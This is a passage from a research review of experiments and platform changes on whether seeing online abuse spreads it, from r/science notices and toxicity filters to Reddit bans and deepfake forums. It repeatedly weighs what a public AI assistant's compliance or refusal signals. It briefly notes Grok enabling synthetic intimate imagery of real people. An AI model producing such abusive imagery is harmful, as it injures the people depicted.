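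The weak result for counter-speech matters here because an assistant's owner can either hide an abusive exchange or leave it up with a refusal attached. But Álvarez-Benjumea and Winter's estimate is too uncertain to show that counter-speech fails, since its margin of error runs from a small increase in hostility to a fall slightly larger than the one from censoring. Their participants also had no reason to expect a rebuke, because nobody could reply to them. Counter-speech may have other benefits. In *Sanctioning hate*, a related set of experiments, participants who saw others object to hate speech were more likely to object themselves, and this was associated with a stronger belief that hate speech was inappropriate.

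### Posted rules, and who joins

People choose whether to take part in an ordinary discussion, so a rule can change who takes part as well as how the same people behave. The largest experiment on posted rules shows how hard it is to tell these effects apart.

The experiment took place on r/science, a discussion board on Reddit that had about 13 million subscribers. For 29 days in 2016, software placed a notice at the top of randomly chosen discussions. According to Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups*, the notice warned that moderators would remove jokes, memes, abuse, off-topic remarks and medical advice, and added, "Our 1,200 moderators encourage respectful discussion." The moderators altered their own pages so that they couldn't tell which discussions had the notice, which kept it from influencing what they removed.

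Matias (2019), in *Preventing Harassment and Increasing Group Participation Through Social Norms*, analysed 2,190 discussions. Without the notice, a first-time commenter had a 52.5% chance of writing something the moderators would allow. The notice raised that chance by about eight percentage points and increased the number of newcomer comments by 70% on average.

Together these figures suggest that the notice made newcomers break the rules less often per comment but more often in total. Suppose that newcomers write 100 comments without the notice, and moderators remove about 48. With the notice, newcomers would write 170, and moderators would remove 39% of them, or about 66. This is rough arithmetic on two separate averages, but Matias (2016) found something similar in the first report of the results. In ordinary discussions, the notice increased the number of removed comments, from newcomers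 and regulars together, by 36%.

The average could also have improved because the notice attracted different commenters, without changing anyone's behaviour. The first 100 comments could be exactly as bad as before, while the notice attracts 70 more from people who like well-run discussions. If the moderators allow 73% of those extra comments, the overall rate rises by the same eight points. Matias (2016) acknowledged in *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation* that the software could only detect accounts that commented, so the experiment can't distinguish the two explanations.

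Rules can also drive people away. In 24 question-and-answer sessions with scientists covered by the 2016 report, a longer notice with different wording cut newcomers' comments by about 65%. That result comes from very few threads, and Matias did not predict it. The drop could be due to the notice's wording, its length or the kind of person who attends such sessions.

The same ambiguity applies to assistants. If abuse on a platform falls after its assistant starts refusing in public, some users may have changed their minds about what is acceptable, or the people who came for the abuse may have left. If they have only left, they may be continuing the abuse elsewhere.

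### Rebukes from strangers

Munger (2016), in *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted*, experimented on 242 white men on Twitter who already used offensive language regularly and had just directed a racial slur at another user. Munger replied to most of them from fake accounts, reminding them that such language hurts real people, and left the others alone as a control group. Each fake account had a cartoon portrait of either a white or a black man, and either a handful of followers or more than 500.

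Only the rebuke from a white man with many followers clearly reduced use of the slur. In the following week, the men who received it cut their use by 0.26 a day more than the control group did. Over a month the difference was 0.11 a day, or an estimated 186 fewer uses among the 50 men in that group. After two months Munger could no longer detect an effect. Among the 84 subjects who showed their real name or photograph, a rebuke from a black man with few followers led to more slurs. This looks like reactance, in which people resist being told what to do, though subgroups that small often produce odd results.

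The experiment measured how often existing abusers offend, not how many people become abusers. It is relevant to assistants mainly because the same words worked or failed depending on who seemed to be speaking. Grok's account has a very large audience, but no user would mistake it for one of his peers. A refusal from it might therefore do little to change what a harasser thinks his own group accepts, though it could still show onlookers what the company accepts.

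### Two experiments in which norm messages failed

Celadin, Panizza and Capraro ran a much larger test in *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges* (2024). They recruited 4,081 Americans and showed most of them one of seven short messages before they entered an imitation Facebook feed. The messages appealed to what others do, what others approve of, personal morality, calm, reason, empathy or reputation. Each participant then saw 14 posts of varying harmfulness and could react to them, comment on them or share them.

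None of the messages reduced engagement with harmful posts. People who had read the descriptive message engaged with the most harmful posts an estimated 1.14 times per ten posts, compared with 1.15 in the control group. The descriptive message did raise engagement with the least harmful posts, from 1.65 to 2.77 per ten.

The study's design weakens the null result as evidence against the norm-signal hypothesis. The "descriptive norm" message asked participants to make decisions by "taking into account what you believe others would do", without telling them what others do. Someone who believes that everybody shares cruel jokes would have no reason to stop. The message also said that such decisions would be "socially accepted", which mixes approval into a treatment that was supposed to be about other people's behaviour. The engagement measure counted an angry reaction to a racist post the same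 as a like, so a rise in disapproval could have hidden a fall in support.

*Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment* (Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen, 2025) randomly divided 520 Americans among six private Reddit groups created for the study, where they discussed 20 political issues over four weeks. Two groups received reminders to stay civil and avoid harassment, two were offered money for commenting, and two had neither. The reminders didn't make comments less toxic or persuade more of the silent members to speak.

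There was little toxicity for the reminders to reduce. The average comment scored 0.11 for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1, and most participants were liberals who largely agreed with one another. The researchers stated the rule but did not remove or penalise comments that broke it. With only two groups per treatment, a few quarrelsome members could have hidden a moderate effect.

The more useful finding from this experiment is that members who saw their group as toxic and disrespectful were more likely never to post. Among members who did post, those who saw the group this way wrote more. These are correlations, but they suggest that a hostile thread can lose people who dislike hostility and keep those who can tolerate it. If abusive threads do the same, later readers will see an even less representative sample of opinion.

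### Why the results differ

Almost all of these treatments conveyed several things at once, which makes it hard to say what worked.

| Treatment | What it conveyed about others' behaviour | What it conveyed about approval | What else it conveyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered litter | Many people litter | Nothing direct | One more piece does little damage |
| Swept litter | Many people litter | Somebody minds | Somebody looks after the place |
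| "Many past visitors" sign | Many people take wood | Implied regret | Thieves often get away with it |
| Hostile comments removed | Few people are hostile | Nothing direct | Very little |
| Counter-speech | Some people are hostile | Others object | Hostility can draw a rebuke |
| r/science notice | Nothing direct | Moderators disapprove | What the rules are, and that 1,200 people enforce them |
| Rebuke on Twitter | Nothing direct | A stranger disapproves | The victim is hurt, and somebody is watching |
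| "Descriptive" message before a feed | Nothing; it asked people to imagine it | Following others is socially accepted | Nothing |
| Civility reminders | Nothing direct | The organisers want civility | Nothing about penalties |

Neither of the failed reminders gave people new evidence about how others behave. Participants who read the descriptive message relied on beliefs they already had, and people in a political discussion hardly need telling that its organisers prefer civility. Litter on the floor and hostile comments in a thread are evidence of what others do, because somebody must have put them there. A public assistant's compliance is also evidence of this kind, because onlookers see an actual request succeed. The failed reminders are therefore a reason to doubt that a company can prevent abuse with a banner about respect, but they are only weak evidence against the norm-signal hypothesis.

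Enforcement probably accounts for some of the difference too. The r/science notice announced a penalty, deletion, that moderators were imposing on nearly half of newcomers' comments. Oswald and colleagues suggest that their own reminders might have worked if somebody had enforced them. If that is right, part of the success on r/science came from fear of deletion or from learning that jokes were against the rules. Neither requires a change in what people believe about others.

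Another possible explanation is that small experiments tend to overestimate effects. The studies with the most striking effects of other people's behaviour had between 100 and 500 participants, while the one that tested seven messages on 4,081 people found no effect on harmful posts. The r/science experiment was large and still found an effect, but its notice dealt mainly with rules and penalties. The evidence for the descriptive norm on its own therefore comes mostly from experiments with littered floors and one on a forum with 180 participants.

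The experiments on swept litter and counter-speech are the closest comparisons to a public refusal, because both leave the offence in view and add a sign of disapproval. Litter swept into piles deterred littering among people whose attention was drawn to it, while counter-speech had no clear effect. The results may not conflict, since both experiments were small and the estimate for counter-speech is compatible with a useful reduction in hostile comments. Hiding hostile comments altogether has somewhat better support, but nobody in that forum knew anything was missing. Users who notice a platform deleting its assistant's replies may react differently.

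## Experiments on whether abuse spreads by exposure

Hiding hostile comments made a German forum more polite, but only 180 people took part. Several larger studies have examined how the amount of abuse people see affects how much they produce. Most of their results can be expressed as an elasticity of abuse with respect to exposure. None of these studies involves an AI assistant, and nearly all of the abuse is verbal.

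### Trolling after a hard quiz

*Anyone Can Become a Troll* (Cheng, Bernstein and colleagues, 2017) tested whether ordinary people will troll under the right conditions. The researchers paid 667 Americans to take a quiz and then join an online discussion. Some participants got easy questions and averaged 11.2 correct answers out of 15. The others got hard questions, averaged 1.9 correct answers, and learned that they had done much worse than average. A questionnaire confirmed that the hard quiz put people in a worse mood.

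Everyone then read a short article urging women to vote for Hillary Clinton over Bernie Sanders in the 2016 Democratic primaries. The article already had three comments, which were either civil or troll posts. Each participant had to add at least one comment. Two raters who didn't know which version a participant had seen judged whether each new comment was trolling.

| Share of new comments that were trolling | Civil comments first | Troll comments first |
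|---|---|---|
| After the easy quiz | 35% | 47% |
| After the hard quiz | 49% | 68% |

Seeing troll comments raised the odds of trolling by 68%, and taking the hard quiz raised them by 89%. Trolling was about twice as common among people who did both as among those who did neither.

The rate was high even in the mildest condition because the definition was broad, covering anything offensive, irrelevant or likely to provoke, including a remark that Ted Cruz had a good chance of becoming president. The experiment therefore shows that many people can be led to write something disruptive, which is very different from abusing a named person. Like the German experiment, it leaves out readers who would not have commented.

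To check the result against real behaviour, Cheng and colleagues analysed 16.5 million comments on CNN.com from 2012 and 2013. They counted a comment as trolling if another user had flagged it as abusive, and they paired discussions of similar length on the same topic. When the opening comment was flagged, 3.1% of later comments were also flagged, compared with 1.7% when it wasn't. When the first three comments were all flagged, 7.1% of later comments were too, though this comparison is based on little more than a hundred pairs.

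These figures exclude anyone who had an earlier flagged or deleted comment, replied to the opening comment, or joined the argument beneath it. They are therefore the closest any of these studies comes to counting new offenders. But some articles are more inflammatory than others on the same topic, which could prompt both a bad opening comment and bad later ones.

Cheng and colleagues also compared threads below the same article, which removes that problem. Users flagged 9.6% of later comments in threads that began with a flagged comment, and 5.9% in other threads. However, later comments in a thread are replies to earlier ones, so some of the difference may come from people retaliating against the troll.

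The number of bad comments mattered too. Among people new to a thread, the chance of the fifth comment being flagged was 2% if none of the previous four had been flagged, 7% if one had, and 49% if all four had. A threshold model would predict a steep rise like this, but a thread on a bitter subject would also tend to have long runs of flagged comments even if commenters didn't influence each other.

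### Hiding toxic posts from real users

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, changed what people saw on the sites they already used. In 2022 they recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter advertisements, to install a browser extension. For the first two weeks, the extension only recorded their activity. It then hid toxic posts, comments and replies on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks for 391 of them, chosen at random.

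An algorithm scored each text from 0 to 1, roughly predicting the share of people who would call it toxic. Toxic meant rude or disrespectful enough that it might drive someone out of a discussion. The extension hid every text that scored above 0.3, usually in less than half a second. This removed about 7% of what the sites would otherwise have displayed and cut the average toxicity of what people saw by 73%.

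The people whose feeds were cleaner also wrote less toxic posts and comments. The average toxicity of what they wrote fell by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter, with no clear effect on YouTube. Nobody had shown them a rule or a norm message, and the extension never hid their own posts. Fear of punishment therefore can't explain the change, though it might on r/science.

The estimates are imprecise. On Twitter, the margin of error runs from a fall of about 10% to one of about 41%. The extension may have worked partly by preventing quarrels, since participants couldn't reply angrily to posts they never saw. Participants opened 24% fewer comment sections on Facebook and 13% fewer on Twitter.

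A bigger limitation for the norm-signal hypothesis is that the study measured the average toxicity of what people wrote, not how many people wrote something abusive. The effect was larger among participants who had seen more toxic content than the median before the experiment. This is consistent with habitual offenders becoming milder, but it could also mean that the extension had more to hide from these users.

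Some of the toxicity may have moved to other sites. Participants with the filter spent 1.8 more minutes a day, an increase of 22%, on 38 other social and messaging sites, mostly on social media such as Reddit. The study measured only the time they spent on these sites, so its results don't include any toxic posts they wrote there.

### Replacing the feed with random posts

*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports an experiment run with an Indian video and image app that resembles TikTok and has about 200 million users. From February 2023, the app stopped personalising the feeds of about 2 million randomly chosen users and showed them random posts in their language instead. Another 6 million kept their usual feeds as a control group. The analysis covers 231,814 active users of the Hindi version and focuses on posts attacking India's Muslim minority.

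In the first month, users with random feeds saw 27% fewer toxic posts than the control group and shared 20% fewer. But their chance of sharing a toxic post once they had seen one rose by 18%. They also spent 35% less time on the app.

The averages cover users who were affected very differently. The fifth of users whose feeds had been most toxic saw 49% fewer toxic posts and shared 34% fewer. The fifth whose feeds had been least toxic saw about 13 toxic posts in the month instead of 10, because a random feed contained more of them than the algorithm's feed had, but they didn't share more toxic posts.

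This second result bears directly on whether exposure creates abusers, because the experiment increased exposure among people who had shown little interest in hate, while most experiments reduce it. If seeing such posts made sharing them feel normal, some of these users should have started sharing them. But exposure rose by only three posts in a month, far fewer than a user might see when an abusive craze takes over a platform.

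Kalra concludes that people's tastes are largely fixed and that they look for content that suits them. A telephone and online survey of more than 8,000 users supports this. It found no difference in political attitudes between the two groups and could rule out a difference as large as five percentage points. Users who had seen the most toxic content reported spending more time on other apps, which is consistent with displacement.

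However, a month is a short time to change anyone's tastes. The finding that people arrive with a taste for hateful posts and keep it doesn't explain where the taste came from. Years of seeing such posts might have helped form it.

### Two experiments on one scale

Kalra estimates the influence of exposure with a model in which each user balances personal taste against what others seem to accept, as judged from the feed. If s is the toxic share of the posts a user shares, q is the toxic share of the feed and p is the toxic share the user would choose from taste alone, then

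s = q^θ × p^(1 − θ).

θ is the weight of the feed in determining what people pass on. At θ = 0, they follow their own tastes regardless of what they see, and at θ = 1, what they pass on matches the feed. Kalra estimates θ at 0.16, so a 1% fall in the toxic share of the feed reduces the toxic share of what people pass on by 0.16%.

In Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues' experiment, Facebook users saw 73% less abuse and wrote 30% less of it. Removing 73% of something takes about 130 successive cuts of 1%, while removing 30% takes about 35. If each 1% cut in exposure has the same proportional effect, the elasticity is therefore 35/130, or 0.27, which is also the result using logarithms. Dividing the percentages directly gives 30/73, or 0.41, but that method is less suitable for large changes.

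| Measure | Fall in exposure | Fall in own behaviour | Elasticity, simple percentages | Elasticity, logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, Facebook: toxicity of posts written | 73% | 30% | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, Twitter: toxicity of posts written | 73% | 25% | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| Kalra: number of toxic posts shared | 27% | 20% | 0.74 | 0.71 |
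| Kalra: toxic share of posts shared, from the model | – | – | – | 0.16 |

Kalra's crude ratio of 0.74 is much higher than the modelled 0.16 because it also captures people using the app less. Suppose a user normally sees 200 posts, 20 of them toxic, and shares 20, two of them toxic. If the user gets bored and all four numbers halve, toxic views and toxic shares both fall by 50%, giving a crude ratio of 1, even though the toxic proportion of posts seen and shared hasn't changed. Kalra attributes about 55% of the fall in toxic sharing to such disengagement. The crude ratio varies widely, from 0.08 among users with the least toxic feeds to 0.69 among those with the most.

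The estimate of 0.16 also has weaknesses. Random assignment alone can't identify it, because everyone in the treated group got much the same mixture of posts. Kalra instead compares how sharing changed among users whose earlier feeds differed, and assumes that those feeds had matched their tastes. In the treated group's raw averages, the toxic share of posts viewed fell by 0.64 percentage points, but the toxic share of posts passed on rose by 0.12. That would fit an influence close to zero at least as well as one of 0.16.

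The figures for writing may be too low because the extension worked only on computers, where participants spent about 60% of their Twitter time and 56% of their Facebook time. If the content on their phones was as toxic as before, their total exposure fell by only 41% to 44%, and the elasticity would be about 0.5 to 0.7.

Sharing a post also differs from writing one. Most users of the Indian app never write posts, and many use it to find things to forward to friends on WhatsApp. They can't forward a post they haven't found, so the number of toxic posts they share is limited by the number they see, while a user can write an insult without seeing any. What strangers on the app accept may also have little effect on forwarding, since the friends' approval matters more. Asking an assistant for an abusive picture is more like writing, because the user chooses a victim and composes a request. But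 it resembles sharing in that the user can copy a request that has already worked.

All of these elasticities are below 1, so exposure amplifies abuse without making it grow indefinitely. The elasticity corresponds to R in the branching model. A value of 0.16 would mean that contagion adds about a fifth to the abuse that would have happened anyway, and a value of 0.4 would mean that it adds about two thirds. These figures would apply to an assistant only if abusive requests spread much as rude comments and hateful posts do, which nobody has tested.

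### Toxic speech in Call of Duty

Randomly exposing people to severe abuse would be unethical, but online games assign strangers to one another millions of times a day. *Uncovering the Viral Nature of Toxicity in Competitive Online Video Games* (Morrier, Mahmassani and Alvarez, 2024) uses two months of data from Call of Duty: Warzone, a shooting game in which players can talk to their teammates. Software called ToxMod monitored the voice chat for harassment, hate speech and similar remarks. The average player used toxic speech in about one match in 400.

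If two teammates are both abusive, it's hard to know why. Either may have provoked the other, an opponent may have provoked both, or they may be friends who enjoy being abusive together. Morrier and colleagues addressed this with an instrumental variable, something that changes a person's exposure but has no other connection with how that person behaves. Their instrument is how often a teammate uses toxic speech in matches with other people. If a player is more abusive than usual when paired with someone who is often toxic in those other matches, the teammate's influence is a likely cause, because the current match can't have affected how the teammate behaved in them.

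They report that having toxic teammates raises a player's chance of toxic speech by "26.1 to 30.3 times" the average player's chance. That figure is for the extreme case, comparing players whose teammates are all toxic with players who have no toxic teammates. In a squad of four, the full effect takes three toxic teammates, and one alone has a third of it. In a pair, one toxic partner is enough for the full effect.

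The multiple is also large because the starting rate is low. The increase is between 2.9 and 7.6 percentage points. Even in a team where everyone else is abusive, more than nine players in ten say nothing that ToxMod detects as toxic. On average, 100 abusive players cause between three and eight of their teammates to become abusive in the same match.

Teammates are toxic about as rarely as players in general, so a 1% rise in toxicity among teammates raises a player's own toxicity by only about 0.03% to 0.08%. Unlike the browser extension experiment, which changed what people saw for six weeks, this estimate covers a single match, so it leaves out any influence that builds up over time.

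Time of day may bias the instrument. Cheng and colleagues found that commenters on CNN.com behaved slightly worse late at night than in the morning. If foul-mouthed gamers tend to play late, their teammates may be more abusive because they are tired rather than because they were exposed to abuse. Morrier and colleagues adjust for each player's usual level of toxicity, but this doesn't account for changes in a player's behavior over the day.

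Morrier, Mahmassani and Alvarez (2025) followed up with *How do the effects of toxicity in competitive online video games vary*, which examined a month of matches in another Call of Duty game and separated the effects of abuse by who it came from. They calculated the instrument from earlier matches only, so a player's present conduct couldn't affect it. A party is a group of players who have chosen to play together.

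| Source of the toxic speech | Increase in a player's chance of toxic speech, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Teammate from another party | 1.6 to 2.1 |
| Opponent, when the player's team won | 5.5 |
| Opponent, when the player's team lost | 13.8 |
| Teammate from the player's own party | 60 to 69 |

The average player used toxic speech in fewer than one in a thousand matches, so even the smallest of these effects is large relative to that rate. The figure for people in the same party is so high that it may partly reflect friends who were already in the mood to trade insults, a bias the instrument might not fully remove. Data on who heard the abuse were also missing for about a third of the toxic remarks.

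The first row is probably the most relevant to a public assistant, because someone who comes across an abusive thread usually doesn't know the person making the request and isn't the target. In the game, abuse from a stranger on the player's own side had the weakest effect.

### Norms, imitation, anger and retaliation

People who see more abuse may produce more of it because they conclude that others accept it. They may also copy an insult because it was funny, without considering what most people think. They may be angry and take it out on whoever is nearby, or want to retaliate against somebody who insulted them. A study that changes only the amount of abuse people see will measure the combined effect of all these reasons.

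Anger alone can increase trolling. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, failing a word puzzle increased trolling about as much as seeing troll comments did, even though it gave people no information about how others behave in comment sections. Reading insults probably puts people in a bad mood too. The experiment measured mood before the discussion, so its results don't show how much of the troll comments' effect came from mood.

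The Call of Duty results suggest that retaliation matters too. Abuse from opponents had a much stronger effect than abuse from teammates from another party, especially after a defeat, which Morrier and colleagues interpret as players hitting back. They had predicted the opposite, since conformity should make people copy their own side more than their opponents. Conformity could still explain part of what happens within groups of friends, whose approval matters more.

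Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues tested whether exposure makes abuse seem normal. After the experiment, they asked participants to rate the toxicity of seven posts. If months of ordinary feeds had made people less sensitive to offensive content, the group without the filter should have rated the posts as milder. The two groups' ratings didn't differ clearly, but the researchers could match only 384 people to their answers, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. Both this test and Kalra's survey of political attitudes measured participants' own views, not their beliefs about what others accept. Those beliefs can change while people's own opinions stay the same, as happened among Americans after the Supreme Court's ruling on same-sex marriage.

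A later experiment suggests that some people react to abuse by comparing themselves favourably with the abuser. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, gave a similar filter to some of 664 users and found that it worsened symptoms of anxiety and depression, possibly because people with cleaner feeds felt less morally superior to others. If so, toxic posts had been making users feel better about their own morals, which is hard to reconcile with users coming to see such posts as acceptable.

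Onlookers have less reason to retaliate against an abusive request to an assistant than against a post in an argument, because the request usually targets someone else. To the extent that the elasticities from Facebook and Twitter reflect quarrels, they probably overstate how far such requests would spread. But they may understate imitation, because a user who copies a successful request gets a picture they may want for its own sake.

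## What happened when platforms and laws changed what was allowed

When a company closes a forum or a legislature passes a law, people who already abuse others have to stop, move elsewhere or carry on anyway. Few researchers have been able to check whether people who left one site resumed on another, so some of the declines they report may be partly due to people moving.

### Reddit's bans

In 2015 Reddit banned r/fatpeoplehate, a forum where more than 150,000 subscribers ridiculed pictures of overweight people, along with a smaller racist forum. Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017), in *You Can't Stay Here*, followed about 25,500 people who had posted in these forums. They paired each with a user of similar forums whose account was about as old, as active and as popular.

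Among the r/fatpeoplehate members, 21% stopped posting on Reddit after the ban, compared with 10% of their counterparts. Those who stayed cut their use of hate words by 91% relative to their counterparts, and members of the racist forum cut theirs by 81%. The researchers found no clear rise in hate words in the forums where ex-members became more active. However, they drew their list of hate words from the two forums' vocabulary, so switching to other insults would look like a drop in hate speech.

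The 91% also exaggerates how far people changed. Di Lizia and Shevchenko (2026) point out in *Can hate speech be banned online?* that the calculation includes what members wrote in the banned forums themselves. Suppose a man wrote nine insults a week in a banned forum and one elsewhere on Reddit. If he keeps writing the one and doesn't take the other nine to another forum, his total falls by 90%. Reddit has fewer insults, but his idea of what is acceptable may not have changed.

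Di Lizia and Shevchenko avoided this problem by excluding the banned forums. They studied June 2020, when Reddit prohibited hateful content and closed about 2,000 forums without suspending their members. They compared roughly 189,000 people who had commented in the larger banned forums with everyone else on the site. After the ban, the affected users wrote about 20% fewer slurs in the rest of Reddit. They also became less hateful relative to other people in the same discussions, so the drop wasn't only due to a move to politer topics. The most active members of the banned forums wrote 10% more comments elsewhere. If their slurs per comment fell by the same 20%, their total slurs elsewhere would still have fallen by about 12%.

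This is good evidence that closing a place where abuse is normal can change how people behave in other places, but it is less clear why. Reddit changed its site-wide rules on the day it closed the forums, and the closures gave their members a clear warning that it would enforce those rules. Slurs also fell about as much among occasional visitors to the banned forums as among people who spent most of their time there. Losing the group's approval should have affected the regulars most, so the result fits the warning better.

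Neither team followed people who left Reddit, but Chandrasekharan and colleagues found 1,536 usernames from r/fatpeoplehate on Voat, a rival site where equivalents of both forums had appeared. They concluded that Reddit had made these users "someone else's problem" and probably hadn't made the internet less hateful.

### Communities that rebuilt elsewhere

Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020), in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, followed two communities that moved off Reddit. Reddit banned r/Incels, for men who call themselves involuntarily celibate, in November 2017. It stopped most users from posting in r/The_Donald, for supporters of Donald Trump, in February 2020. Leaders of both communities set up their own websites and urged members to move. The table compares the 120 days before each restriction with the 120 days after.

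| Community | People posting on Reddit | People posting on the new site | Posts and comments on Reddit | Posts and comments on the new site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incels | 18,088 | 2,270 | 358,000 | 411,000 |
| The_Donald | 80,002 | 38,510 | 2.95 million | 2.67 million |

Both communities lost a far larger share of their posters than of their posts. The incels lost 87% of their posters, yet those who remained wrote more in total than the whole forum had before. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues still report a significant fall in posting in both communities, based on how daily activity changed around the move rather than on these totals. By matching usernames across sites, they found that the people who moved had been the most active members, and that these people individually posted less after the move. The Trump supporters also became more toxic, while the incels showed little clear change.

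The number of newcomers, which is more relevant to the norm-signal hypothesis, fell in both communities. A forum on Reddit can attract people who were looking for something else, but hardly anyone reaches a standalone incel site by accident. We would expect fewer newcomers if watching such a community draws people in, but also if there is latent demand, meaning that people who would have liked the community all along never find it.

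Closing a whole platform had a different result. Parler, a social network popular with the American far right, went offline from 11 January to 25 February 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol. In *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media*, Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2023) studied browsing data from panels covering 112,705 people. Rivals such as Gab and Rumble grew, and total activity on fringe social media rose while Parler was offline, which looks like full displacement.

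Other cases fall in between. Vu (2023), in *No Easy Way Out*, examined an extremist forum that several technology firms tried to force offline. Its users returned within weeks, but its activity and traffic ended up at about half their former level. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) found a decline in Google searches and Wikipedia page views, which aren't tied to the platform that removed the influencer. These measure attention rather than abuse, but the difference from Parler's result is plausible. Parler's users were committed and had similar networks to go to, whereas much of an influencer's audience is casual and may not bother to look elsewhere.

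### Removing leaders and deleting comments on Facebook

Thomas and Wahedi (2023) studied this difference between committed and casual followers on Facebook in *Disrupting hate*. Both worked at Meta, Facebook's owner. On six occasions, Facebook removed several hundred core members of a hate organisation at once, and the researchers tracked 26,359 people who had been seeing or engaging with those members' posts. The removal dates depended on how quickly investigators gathered evidence, so the researchers could compare these people with audiences whose organisation was still in place.

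The audience saw an average of 4.9 items of hateful content per day before a removal and nearly half an item less afterward. The drop remained when the researchers excluded everything the removed members had posted. People also wrote slightly less hateful content, but they wrote less of everything, so the hateful share didn't change.

The least engaged followers cut back immediately. The most engaged saw and wrote more hate at first, but within two months they too had fallen below their earlier level. Reactance predicts this pattern.

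Thomas and Wahedi couldn't observe other platforms. They argue that the closest followers had nowhere else to meet the organisation, because otherwise they would have left Facebook at once instead of becoming more active there. That is a fair point about the first weeks, but it doesn't explain the later decline. By then, some of these followers may have found the organisation on another site.

*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) is a more precise study of what happens after individual comments are hidden or deleted. It covers 412 million Facebook comments from the summer of 2022. Facebook's software scores each comment for how likely it is to break the rule against violence and incitement, then hides comments above one threshold and deletes those above a higher one. The study compares comments just above and just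 below each threshold. These comments are almost identical, so any sudden difference in what happens next is probably an effect of the hiding or deletion.

People whose comments were deleted also received a warning. Over the next week, first-time offenders had an average of 0.12 fewer comments hidden or deleted than people just below the threshold, who averaged 0.23. The effect was still present after four weeks, when they were commenting about as much as before. They may have learned the rule, become afraid of breaking it, or learned to phrase threats so that the software missed them.

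Other people in the thread received no warning and saw no sign that a comment had been deleted. Yet in threads with 20 or fewer earlier comments, a deletion prevented about 0.9 later violations by people other than the comment's author (margin of error 0.2 to 1.5). This resembles the German forum, where participants wrote fewer hostile comments when they saw none. But Facebook had already hidden the comments just below the deletion threshold, so readers would have seen them only by changing a setting. Deleting comments that so few people could see probably didn't have a large effect on what they thought acceptable. The threads also had 13 fewer comments on average, compared with a norm of about 28, so deletion may have worked mostly by ending quarrels.

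Hiding a comment is the better test of visibility because it does little besides remove the comment from most readers' sight. It had no clear effect. In short threads, later violations by other people changed by 0.05, with a margin of error from a fall of 0.07 to a rise of 0.16. These were borderline comments, and a single one may be too little to change anyone's view of a whole site. Still, the comparison covered about 900,000 threads, which makes this one of the stronger results against the idea that people pick up abuse from each example they see.

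### Twitter after its change of owner

There is less evidence on loosening rules than on tightening them, because platforms seldom announce in advance that they will allow more abuse. The best-known case is Twitter, now X, which Elon Musk bought on 27 October 2022 after promising to moderate less. Most of the staff left within a month, including many who had worked on safety.

In *Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots*, Hickey, Schmitz and colleagues (2023) collected two months of posts from 195 people who had posted something hateful in October or November 2022. The hateful share of their posts quadrupled immediately after Musk bought Twitter. It then fell, but later peaks still tended to be above the highest level of the month before the purchase. In the first few days, people were probably testing whether the old rules still applied, so the later level is a better guide to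 lasting change.

The team's sampling method probably exaggerates the jump. If hateful posts became more common after the purchase for any reason, more of the sample would be people whose worst day came after it. Because everyone in the sample had posted hate, their posts can't show whether anyone had been drawn into posting it.

*X under Musk's leadership* (Hickey, Fessler and colleagues, 2025) covers a longer period, using posts sampled from January 2022 to June 2023. The weekly number of hateful posts was about 50% higher after Musk bought the platform, while ordinary posts rose by 8%. Without the worst week, the increase in hateful posts was still 44%. Likes on hateful posts rose by 70%. The higher level lasted for at least seven months, too long to be a brief burst of users testing the limits.

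The increase can't all be attributed to looser rules. X also reinstated users it had suspended for promoting hate, and the US midterm elections took place less than two weeks after the purchase. In April 2023, a beer company's advertisement featuring a transgender influencer set off a boycott and a wave of abuse. That same month, X deleted protections for transgender people from its policy. Transphobic posts more than tripled over the period, while racist posts rose by 42%. This uneven rise suggests that the political arguments of the time contributed substantially.

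Hateful posts began to increase just before Musk took over Twitter, when moderators were still enforcing the old rules. Hickey and colleagues suggest that users anticipated what he would allow. If so, users' beliefs about his attitude affected their behaviour before enforcement changed, much as an injunctive norm would. But users who merely expected to escape punishment would have behaved the same way.

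Neither analysis shows whether the total rose, because people who had been posting slurs on Gab may have returned to a platform with a larger audience. The researchers counted posts rather than people, so the 50% figure may not mean there were more offenders.

### A law, a closure and three deepfake sites

All of these cases concern words. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studies synthetic intimate imagery, the closest case to the kind of abuse that Grok enabled. On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether real or AI-made, and requires platforms to remove them on request. President Trump had said he would sign it. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for deepfake pornography,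 closed, saying that a "critical service provider" had withdrawn permanently.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro examined what happened next on three other sites. Website A, which they left unnamed to avoid sending it visitors, is a large forum with a section for fakes of public figures. Website B, also unnamed, is an imageboard where users label their own posts. The third is 4chan, an anonymous site with a board for sexual requests. In a sample of 1,000 thread-opening posts on that board, 86% asked for synthetic intimate imagery. The targets were mostly private individuals, such as girlfriends, wives, colleagues and classmates.

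Simply comparing posts before and after April would be misleading, because the sites might have been growing anyway. The researchers therefore built a synthetic control for each section, a weighted average of other sections on the same site. They chose the weights so that the average matched the deepfake section as closely as possible before the event. If Y is the number of weekly posts in the deepfake section, Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the numbers in the comparison sections, and the weights w₁, w₂ and so on are zero or more and add up to 1, then

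effect in a given week = Y − (w₁Y₁ + w₂Y₂ + …).

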